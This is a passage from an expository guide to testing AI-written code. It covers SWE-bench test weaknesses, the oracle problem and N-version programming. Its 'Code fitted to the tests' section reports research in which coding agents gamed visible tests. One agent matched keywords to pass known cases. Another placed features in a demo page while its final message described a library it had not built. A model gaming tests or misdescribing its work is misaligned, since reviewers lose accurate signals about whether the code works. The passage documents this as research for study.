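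A tester can get round this by adding a line that stops the program whenever a part is negative. The fault then causes a crash, which the fuzzer can find. With such checks, fuzzing and property-based testing differ mainly in scale and tools. Fuzzing works especially well on programs that read complicated data from untrusted sources, such as image files, where a crash can be a security problem. A long run without a crash also gives some evidence about the remaining risk, though estimating that risk requires statistics.

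### SWE-bench Verified and the plausible-but-wrong patch

`split` is four lines long and has a known fault. For larger programs, much of the evidence about how often tests miss faults comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass two kinds of hidden tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others passed before and should still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company made a cleaner version,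 SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500.

The tests come from the change that originally resolved the issue, so the project's developers wrote them to check one particular fix. They may not reliably distinguish other correct fixes from incorrect ones. A plausible-but-wrong patch is one that passes the available tests but is incorrect. The benchmark counts it as a success, and a team that relies on the same tests would release it.

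Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to find out how common such patches are by strengthening the tests and grading the patches again. They did this in two stages, which use coverage and mutation testing much as a tester of `split` would:

1. A model (GPT-5) reads the issue, the official fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program works out which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes further tests for those that no test has run.
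2. The model writes wrong patches on purpose, each of which has to pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the official fix. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model adds a test that rejects it. If a patch is equivalent to the official fix but fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The second-stage mutants are more useful than mutants that swap plus and minus signs because they resemble mistakes a programmer might make. The method also has an official fix to compare with, which a team about to release new code usually lacks.

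One task asks for a change in how Django, a Python web framework, passes a password to a database program. The official fix converts the password to text because the call accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a password that was not text.

On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.78 per cent. (An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it edit and run code.) The leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent, moving it from first place to fifth. In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had previously passed now failed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as wrong logic and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled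 the main case but not the edge cases.

The extra tests that the model wrote at the start exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run brought this to 198, and adding the deliberately wrong patches brought it to 251. Once there was a reasonable set of tests, coverage therefore added only 8 tasks, while mutation added 53.

The figure of 19.78 per cent depends on the new tests being fair. The researchers found that the new tests for 53 tasks required details of the official fix that a correct patch could omit, and they repaired those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, about 15 per cent.

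Some unfair tests probably remain. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked the SWE-ABS labels on 90 Django patches. They decided that eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. In most of those cases, the failing test had checked something like the name of a helper function. Three of the 30 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong, on inputs that no test had tried. That left 55 wrong patches, and for 32 of them the issue may not require what the failing test checks. A model made that judgement, so it is not final either. For example, it is debatable whether an issue about passing a password to another program requires support for passwords that aren't text.

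The results suggest that a substantial minority of the passing patches behaved differently from the official fix on inputs the original tests didn't cover, and that some of those differences were real faults. The patches came from agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025, so the rate for current models may differ. Harder tasks don't seem to solve the problem. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 percentage points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified.

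### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail correct code. OpenAI gave this as a reason for replacing the original SWE-bench set when it announced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, because the original tests were often too specific or unrelated to the issue. The problem remained in SWE-bench Verified despite its three-person reviews.

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 tasks, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. It concluded that 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value to expect). The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a correct solution that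 used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they are not a random sample. A task that rejects correct answers is very likely to end up in such a group. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 59 per cent of the 138 but 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. It did not examine the rest, so the 59 per cent figure cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. The selection also makes the audit a poor way to find tests that are too weak, because models tend to pass them easily.

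OpenAI also found that the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. This can hide an unfair test, because a model may pass by using details from its training data. In one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes.

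OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two groups reviewed those in depth. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4 per cent of all 731), while engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

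This audit has a different sampling limit, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth and the count leaves out any broken tasks among them. The reviewers also knew that every task they saw had been flagged, which may have made them stricter. Some flaws could make the benchmark too lenient. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix, but the agents found this in only 4.1 per cent.

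The same test suite can therefore be too strict and too weak at once, and a pass rate combines the two errors without showing either. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that anyone who publishes a leaderboard should include audit results and a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume. The same audit and list would also be useful inside a company. If a test fails only because a function has an unexpected name, someone should correct the test before a programmer or a model changes good code to pass it.

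### Whether coverage and mutation scores predict fault detection

People deciding whether to release software often get a coverage figure, and occasionally a mutation score, for model-written tests. Two studies from 2026 examined whether these numbers indicate how well the tests find faults.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, selected 318 methods (functions in Java) from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each method has a buggy and a repaired version. Eleven models wrote tests for both versions of every method, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 model settings and 101,123 tests. A set of tests counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

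When the models wrote their tests from the repaired code, branch coverage and mutation score both worked well for comparing models. The correlation with the share of bugs a model's tests detected was 0.861 for average branch coverage and 0.863 for mutation score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Each correlation is based on only 13 data points. The pattern mostly persisted when the researchers compared test suites of equal size, whereas in earlier studies of mainly human-written tests, such relationships largely disappeared once suite size was held constant.

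Among test suites from a single model, the correlations were weak. A team preparing a release usually has tests from one model and wants to know whether a particular suite is good enough. High coverage may show that the model generally writes good tests, but it is little help in judging whether one of its suites is better than another.

When the models wrote their tests from the buggy code, the link between coverage and bug detection was weak even across models. Higher coverage of buggy code can mean that the tests record more of its wrong behaviour as correct. For example, one Java method was supposed to compare two pieces of text, but wrongly reported a difference if Java stored them as different types of object. A model that was given the repaired code wrote a test that expected "abc" to equal "abc" in the other type, but when it was given the buggy code, it wrote a test that expected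 them to differ. Both tests run the comparison, but the second one fails only if somebody repairs the bug.

The researchers did not calculate mutation scores for the buggy code, because the method requires every test to pass on the unchanged program. A test that exposes the bug fails on that program, so the tester would have to discard the most useful tests before starting.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where models write both the code and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks, using both the original descriptions and deliberately defective ones. The researchers ran each program alongside a reference solution and counted it as faulty if the outputs differed, which gave 73,785 faulty programs. They kept only those with faults that fewer than a quarter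 of the available tests could trigger, then took the hardest to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066 programs.

They then simulated a tester who picks from a pool of model-written tests and keeps a test only if it raises the suite's score on the chosen measure. The tester stops when the suite scores as high as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and each measure. A suite triggered a fault if one of its inputs made the faulty program's output differ from the reference, and detected it if the test's own expected answer also exposed the mistake.

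| Measure used to choose the tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

These averages don't support the abstract's claim that mutation testing is marginally better than coverage. The best measure varied by benchmark, and none was much better than picking tests at random.

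The more important result is that the inputs were reasonably good but the oracles were nearly useless, as the difference between the two columns shows. About a third of the time, a suite contained an input that made the program go wrong, but the expected answer almost never exposed the error. A test of `split` would have the same flaw if it divided 2 cents over four equal weights and listed 1, 1, 1, −1 as the right answer.

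The detection rate of 1 to 2 per cent applies only to faults that Hamidi and colleagues selected for being hard to find. They discarded 43,272 of the faulty programs because almost any testing would expose them. The programs were short and the models fairly small, and some of the "faults" may be reasonable readings of a description the researchers deliberately made vague.

To see whether the faulty code was misleading the models, the researchers kept the inputs that triggered faults but asked for new expected answers based only on the task description. For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case it rose from 1 to 28.6 per cent, which still left more than two thirds of the faults undetected. The study reports no change for suites chosen by coverage, which is hard to explain, since better expected answers should have helped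 those too.

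## Keeping the tests independent of the code's author

In the tests that Hamidi and colleagues studied, the expected answers were wrong, so trying more inputs would have helped little. The tester needs expected answers that don't depend on the mistake in the code, and these are hard to get when the same model writes both the code and the answers.

### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding out the right output for a given input. A person can work out simple cases by hand, but this is slow, and nobody can do it for something like a weather simulation. Recording the program's own output as the expected answer is quick, but any fault in that output becomes part of the test.

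A test can also depend on the program less obviously, by copying its method. Suppose a model that has just written `split` adds this test:

```
def test_split():
    total, weights = 2, [1, 1, 1, 1]
    W = sum(weights)
    expected = [(2*total*w + W) // (2*W) for w in weights]
    expected[-1] += total - sum(expected)
    assert split(total, weights) == expected
```

The test uses the input that fails. It computes the expected answer as 1, 1, 1, −1, the function returns the same, and the test passes. It would also pass for any other total and weights. The test runs every line of `split`, and with enough inputs it would kill every mutant that behaves differently from the original. A suite of such tests could therefore reach 100 per cent on the usual measures, coverage and mutation score, without being able to detect a fault in the formula.

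A tester can repeat the code's error without literally copying it. Someone who understands the task as "round each share and give the difference to the last recipient" will also get −1 by hand, and may accept it as an odd consequence of the rules. A tester who instead reasons that two cents among four people means one cent each for two of them can't repeat the rounding rule's error, because they never use the rule.

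According to a January 2026 post on ploeh blog, people trust a test partly because they have seen it fail. A test for a feature that doesn't exist yet should fail until somebody writes the code. Tests that a model generates for existing code skip this step, so the post suggests temporarily breaking the code to see whether the tests fail. This is mutation testing by hand. It finds tests that check nothing, but it would not expose the copied formula.

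### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when the model has already produced faulty code. To collect faulty programs, they had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python exercises, and ran the solutions against the exercises' own tests. They kept programs that gave at least one wrong answer, and discarded those that crashed or failed more than half the tests, because almost any testing would find such faults. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

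They then asked for tests in two ways. In one, the conversation already contained the request for code and the faulty program as the model's reply. In the other, the model saw only the task description, in a new conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25 per cent. All five models did better without the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

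Both rates are low, and even the better tests missed three quarters of the faults. This is partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose and the models were fairly small. Neither rate is therefore a good guide to other code, but the difference between them is more informative.

The researchers call the second arrangement test-driven, meaning that the tests come before the code, but nobody wrote code to satisfy those tests. The two arrangements differed in what information the model was given. A team can therefore get the same benefit after the code exists by asking for tests in a new conversation that contains only the requirement.

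Asking the model to summarize the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests did not make up for showing it the code. With each of these instructions, its tests detected 13 to 16 percentage points fewer of the faults than tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to check its work, compared with 4,374 from the description, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, as it was above 95 per cent in nearly every case. The tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, which suggests that their advantage was in the expected answers.

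Giving a model both the description and the code raised detection by only 1.9 points over giving it the code alone. On one set of exercises, even tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions beat tests written with the code in view by 10.6 to 14 points.

### Tests that defend the bug

Real bugs from larger projects show the same effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 318 buggy Java methods and 13 model settings, as in their work on coverage. They call a test "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, and "effective" if it does the opposite. They also tried replacing the code with a short description of its purpose, written by a model that had read the buggy code.

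| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| The buggy code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Only a description written after looking for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |

Models that saw the buggy code wrote more tests that expected the buggy behavior than tests that exposed it. Seeing the repaired code nearly tripled the share of tests that exposed the bug, but a tester who already had the repaired code would not need those tests to find it. Even then, more than nine in ten tests did not expose the bug, usually because they never exercised it.

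These figures are shares of tests, so they cannot be compared with the 14 and 25 per cent of faults in the previous experiment. Counted by method, the models' tests exposed an average of about 45 of the 318 bugs (14 per cent) when written from the buggy code and 87 (27 per cent) when written from the best descriptions. The two studies agree surprisingly well, but some of that must be luck, because the researchers chose their faults so differently.

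A description helps only if it leaves out the bug. The researchers read all 636 descriptions from two of the models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had presented the bug as intended behaviour in 15 per cent of cases and described the correct behaviour in 62 per cent. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21 and 47 per cent. The model had to guess the purpose from names and surrounding code, so a requirement written by the person who wanted the program should be more accurate. The code also had to be hidden, since telling a model to look for mistakes and then write tests gave no real improvement when it could still see the buggy code.

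Using a stronger model won't necessarily help. The models that wrote the most effective tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. A model that is good at working out what code does will also be good at it when the code is faulty.

### Code fitted to the tests

The code can also depend on the tests if its author can see them. A model could pass the 100-cent test by returning 33, 33, 34 whenever it receives that test's inputs, though most cases are less blatant.

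*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in Django. An administration page showed the stored value `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotation marks instead of double ones. A model wrote a test containing that example, then revised its patch until the test passed. The revised patch converted values to the right format, but displayed the placeholder for an empty field when it could not convert a value. The project's own test, which the model had not seen, checked that the page showed such values unchanged.

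The researchers tried this on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed a test it had generated from the issue, but 50 of them (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the share was 33 per cent. When a patch failed its generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test. After these revisions, 22 more of Claude's patches passed their generated tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests.

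Newer models do this too. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models had to build or improve software agents using a set of visible cases. An agent delivered by DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on cases it had not seen. In 14 of 25 attempts to optimize an existing agent, the model fitted it to the visible cases. Some of these agents looked for keywords in a task and followed prepared instructions for the categories in the visible cases.

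The usual remedy is to keep some tests hidden. Hidden tests exposed the fitted code in both studies, but they are less effective at preventing it. Ahmed and colleagues also hid the generated tests from Claude, telling it only whether they passed and some details about the code. Of the 18 patches that then passed the generated tests, 13 failed the project's tests, which is no better than before. Reporting results after every attempt gives the author something to fit the code to, even if the tests stay hidden.

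Hidden tests can also be weak, as those in SWE-bench often were. Yu and colleagues strengthened such tests with deliberately wrong patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing the same, and including some patches that return a fixed answer for a known example.

A hidden test also can't detect a violation of a requirement it doesn't check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component for web pages in a different programming framework. The task explicitly required a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests and see the names of any that failed, but not the tests' code. The tests operated a demonstration page, because a library has no visible behaviour until a program uses it.

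The six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. One agent that had access never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. The other 11 runs with access passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had put at least one major function, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, although the agent's final message listed the library's parts.

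The researchers confirmed this by disabling the library's code for resizing columns. In one run with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library wasn't doing the resizing. In another run, 12 of them failed. Eighteen runs of one task are too few to show how common this is. A test that used the library from a second page would probably have caught the problem, but somebody would have had to suspect that the first page wasn't using the library.

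### N-version programming

If an author's tests are not independent enough of that author's code, a tester can compare the work of several authors. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the majority answer is used. A tester can also run the versions on the same inputs before release and investigate every disagreement, without knowing the right answers beforehand.

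Both uses work best when the specification allows only one right answer. If it leaves open who gets the spare cent, one correct version of `split` might divide 100 cents into 34, 33, 33 and another into 33, 33, 34.

The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. If version A fails on a random input with probability p_A and version B with probability p_B, independence means that both fail with probability p_A × p_B. For three versions that each fail with probability p, the vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail, which has the probability

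3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each version fails on 5,000 inputs in a million, p is 0.005 and the vote fails on about 75 in a million. With more versions, the vote fails even less often.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification without communicating with students at the other university. Each version had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such shared failures are called common-mode failures. Later analysis traced most of them to a few kinds of mistake, mainly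 in geometric calculations.

### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which doesn't require the programmers to copy or even know each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

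mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, so we should expect separately written versions to fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

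The effect can be large. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and half of all versions fail on each of them and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails on 5,000 inputs in a million, as before, but two versions fail together on 2,500 instead of the 25 that independence predicts. With three versions, the majority is wrong on half of the hard inputs, so the vote fails as often as a single version does. If more than half of all versions failed on the hard inputs, the vote would fail more often than a single version.

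Dividing 2 cents among four people may well be a hard input in this sense, because it is natural to write `split` by rounding each share and correcting the last one. Three models could all return the same wrong answer, 1, 1, 1, −1, and the vote would be unanimous. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later argued that deliberately different development methods could help. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, such as one that rounds every share down and then distributes the spare cents one by one.

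### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models, each running in one of five coding agents, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

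The researchers then ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had written themselves. Twenty-seven versions never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the versions failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because an input counts once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. The 21 versions that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the versions came from different coding agents.

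Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A version with this fault would wrongly calculate that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. Writing a version in a different programming language doesn't prevent this mistake. Smaller groups of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles that are almost equal.

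The researchers then formed every possible group of three versions and took a majority vote.

| | Single versions | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| With no observed failures | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The improvement is real, but comparing the two means overstates it. The worst version accounts for more than half of all the failures, and the mean for the other 47 is about 173. Most of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting one bad program. The published counts also imply that if the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131. The study used only one specification,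 which has been public for decades, so the models' training data may have included discussions of it.

The same data are more encouraging for a tester who wants to find faults before release and doesn't need the vote. In 656 (84 per cent) of the 777 possible pairs with at least one faulty version, the two versions failed on different inputs, so comparing their outputs over the million inputs would have revealed a disagreement. All the versions had passed the 200 acceptance tests. The comparison works this well largely because more than half of the versions never failed, which a tester can't count on with a harder program.

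### How much of the possible gain remains

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers removed solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They then counted a single solution, or a majority vote of several, as correct if it passed every remaining test for the problem. The average share correct was 0.88 for single solutions, 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five.

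Voting among three versions delivered 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The proportion was almost the same for five versions, at 44%.

| How the versions were chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

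Using different models therefore helps more than changing the language, and rewording the prompt makes little difference. Failures also coincided more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The best pair of models reached 0.97, below the 0.98 that one of them, GPT-OSS, reached alone. A team that knows which model is best for its kind of problem may gain nothing by adding weaker ones.

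These ratios are not directly comparable with the fall from 387 to 131 in the interceptor experiment, because that experiment counted failing inputs for one program rather than problems solved completely. The researchers also excluded very easy and very hard contest problems, and did not test the largest models available. But in both studies, using several versions together worked better than using an average single version, though the improvement was far smaller than the independence formula predicts.

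### Where a tester can get independent answers

The simplest choice is to write the tests from the requirement before anyone writes the code. For `split`, a person could list a few totals and weights with the amount each recipient should get, including a case where the total is smaller than the number of recipients. Because the code doesn't exist yet, these amounts can't be copied from its formula. The code and the tests still share the requirement, so both may treat percentages as relative weights. If the same model writes both, even in separate conversations, they also reflect the same tendencies in interpreting requirements. Withholding some of the tests from whoever writes the code is sensible.

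A second option is to have another model write the tests, or write its own version of the program for comparison. This avoids depending on one model's habits, but both models still work from the same requirement, share much of their training material and struggle with the inputs that are hard for everyone. Asking another model to review the code has the same limitation. Running the same model again is a poor substitute. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 attempted 50 SWE-bench tasks five times each. On 19 of them, it submitted a patch every time but never solved the task. A model's patches on such tasks tended to be very similar, which suggests that it kept misreading the issue in the same way.

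If the new code replaces an older program, the tester can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. An old program is often the best oracle available, because years of use have exposed many of its faults and it can produce expected results for as many inputs as the tester likes. But the comparison treats its remaining faults as correct behavior. Ma and colleagues made this explicit by requiring the agent in their experiment to reproduce any bugs in the original component. The old program can't be used to check new features, and if the model read its code while writing the replacement, the two may share faults that nobody has noticed. Someone also has to decide whether each difference is a fault, a repair or an acceptable change, such as giving the spare cent to a different person.

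For some standard tasks, such as encryption, the tester can use published test vectors, lists of inputs with the correct outputs. The people who compile them have no connection with the new code, and other programmers have usually checked the answers against their own programs. But the lists include few of the possible inputs and rarely cover matters outside the standard, such as what a program should do when it runs out of memory. They are also public, so a model may have learned them in training or fitted its code to them. Nobody publishes test vectors for one company's rules on dividing a payment, so the expected answers for `split` would have to come from another source.

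## Reviewing code by eye, and why unfamiliar logic errors get through

A person who knows how the company divides its payments could supply the expected answers for `split`. If that person reviews the code, they might object to a negative payout that no test checks for. But they have to notice the problem while reading, often in a few minutes and with other changes waiting for review.

### What a reviewer does

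A reviewer usually first works out what the code is for from its description, names and comments, then follows the code and compares what it does with what they think it should do. Nobody can check every line equally carefully, so experienced reviewers look first where they have seen mistakes before, such as at the limits of a loop or a division where the divisor might be zero.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) watched 32 practitioners review code. Most said they read a file from top to bottom and followed the execution path when they reached a call to another function. This is a sensible way to understand a program, but it keeps the reader's attention on the code that is there.

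Teams also review code for reasons other than finding faults, such as sharing knowledge of it. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which most changes resulting from reviews concerned structure and documentation, and only a minority corrected how the program worked. Time also limits what reviewers find. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) called a race condition "borderline impossible to catch on the fly" and added that nobody would find one in three minutes.

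### Why familiar faults are easier to find

Programmers read familiar code in chunks. They recognize a loop that adds up a list as "a sum" without tracing each step, which makes reading fast enough to be practical. Familiar faults also stand out, because the reader knows what the chunk should look like. Someone who has often seen loops stop one item too early will check the limit almost automatically.

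An unfamiliar logic error doesn't stand out in this way. Each chunk may be correct while the mistake is in how the chunks combine, or in an unwritten assumption about the input. The reviewer can still find it by asking the right question, but experience doesn't prompt them to ask it. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), their detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on how obscure the business rule was, though each experiment used only five functions.

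Missing code is harder to see than wrong code, which is at least on the screen and may look odd. To notice a missing line, the reviewer has to expect it, which means knowing the requirement it would have met. Some evidence for this comes from *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), in which programmers judged their own work on two security tasks, knowing that the researchers would assess its security. None of the programs was fully secure, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On one of the tasks, only four people recognized that their solution was insecure. The researchers suggest that participants were unaware of important security requirements. Using GitHub Copilot made no significant difference to these self-assessments, so this kind of overconfidence doesn't seem to require AI.

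Tidy, conventional code also tends to lower suspicion. Confused people often write confusing code, so reviewers of human code can reasonably treat clumsy names and tangled logic as warnings. A model can write clean, well-named code even when the logic is wrong. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that some of the engineers interviewed described recognizable patterns in AI suggestions, and says these patterns can create a false sense of familiarity and reliability.

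An eye-tracking experiment by Park and others, which Khojah and colleagues summarize, fits this concern. People spent as long on code with faulty logic as on code with correct logic, but they spent less time on code that was easier to read because it had less nesting (fewer conditions and loops inside one another). They may still have found some of the mistakes.

Chacón Sartori asked models for a program that assigns tasks to several workers at once, under complicated rules about which tasks must come first and which can go together. He reports that models readily use standard locks, which stop two workers from changing the same data at the same time, but often fail to keep the overall record of tasks consistent. A reviewer who checks for locks will find them and may be falsely reassured.

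### Reading `split`

The function has only three lines between its heading and its return statement. The first adds up the weights. The second rounds each share to the nearest cent with a standard formula. A reviewer who recognizes the formula may approve of it for avoiding fractions, which often cause errors in programs that handle money.

By now the reviewer has probably thought of the usual problem with rounding, that the parts may not add up to the total. The next line deals with exactly that:

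```
parts[-1] += total - sum(parts)
```

The function doesn't limit how far the adjustment can reduce the last part. The adjustment looks like a careful repair, so a reviewer can easily conclude that the author understood the problem and move on. The `+=` makes the missing limit harder to notice because it looks as if the last recipient is getting a spare cent.

The author could have written the line differently:

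```
parts[-1] = total - sum(parts[:-1])
```

This version gives the last recipient whatever remains after the others have their parts, and it always produces the same result as the original. The fault is still there, but a reviewer would more naturally ask whether the other parts could add up to more than the total. How easily a reviewer finds a fault can therefore depend on wording that doesn't change what the program does.

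To find the fault in either version, the reviewer has to work out how large the adjustment can be. With four recipients it can reach 2 cents, which may be more than the last recipient's part. The arithmetic takes less than a minute, but it is hard to suspect a line that looks like the solution.

### Whether machines make different mistakes

Most reviewers learned where to look for mistakes from code that people wrote. If models make different kinds of mistakes, which is disputed, reviewers may look in the wrong places. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) raises this concern about both review habits and code-checking tools.

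The most direct evidence that language models make unfamiliar errors comes from *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024). Two researchers independently labelled what was wrong with 333 faulty Python functions written by three models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, and identified ten patterns. Some, such as calls to functions that don't exist, seem typical of machines, while others, such as missing corner cases, would be familiar to any programmer.

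One function had to return a program's command-line options as a space-separated string. The model's code collected the options correctly but then sorted them, which nobody had asked for. Tambon and colleagues argue that a human would rarely add such a step. That seems plausible, but they did not label a matching set of human bugs for comparison. The request didn't specify an order, so a person who read only the request could reasonably accept the sorted answer.

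*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java by human developers, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused constructs and leftover debugging code. The human code had more problems that make maintenance difficult. The same researchers' 2026 comparison added C and covered 787,562 functions, each with implementations that GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had generated from its description. It concluded that the defect profiles "differ in kind, not only in degree".

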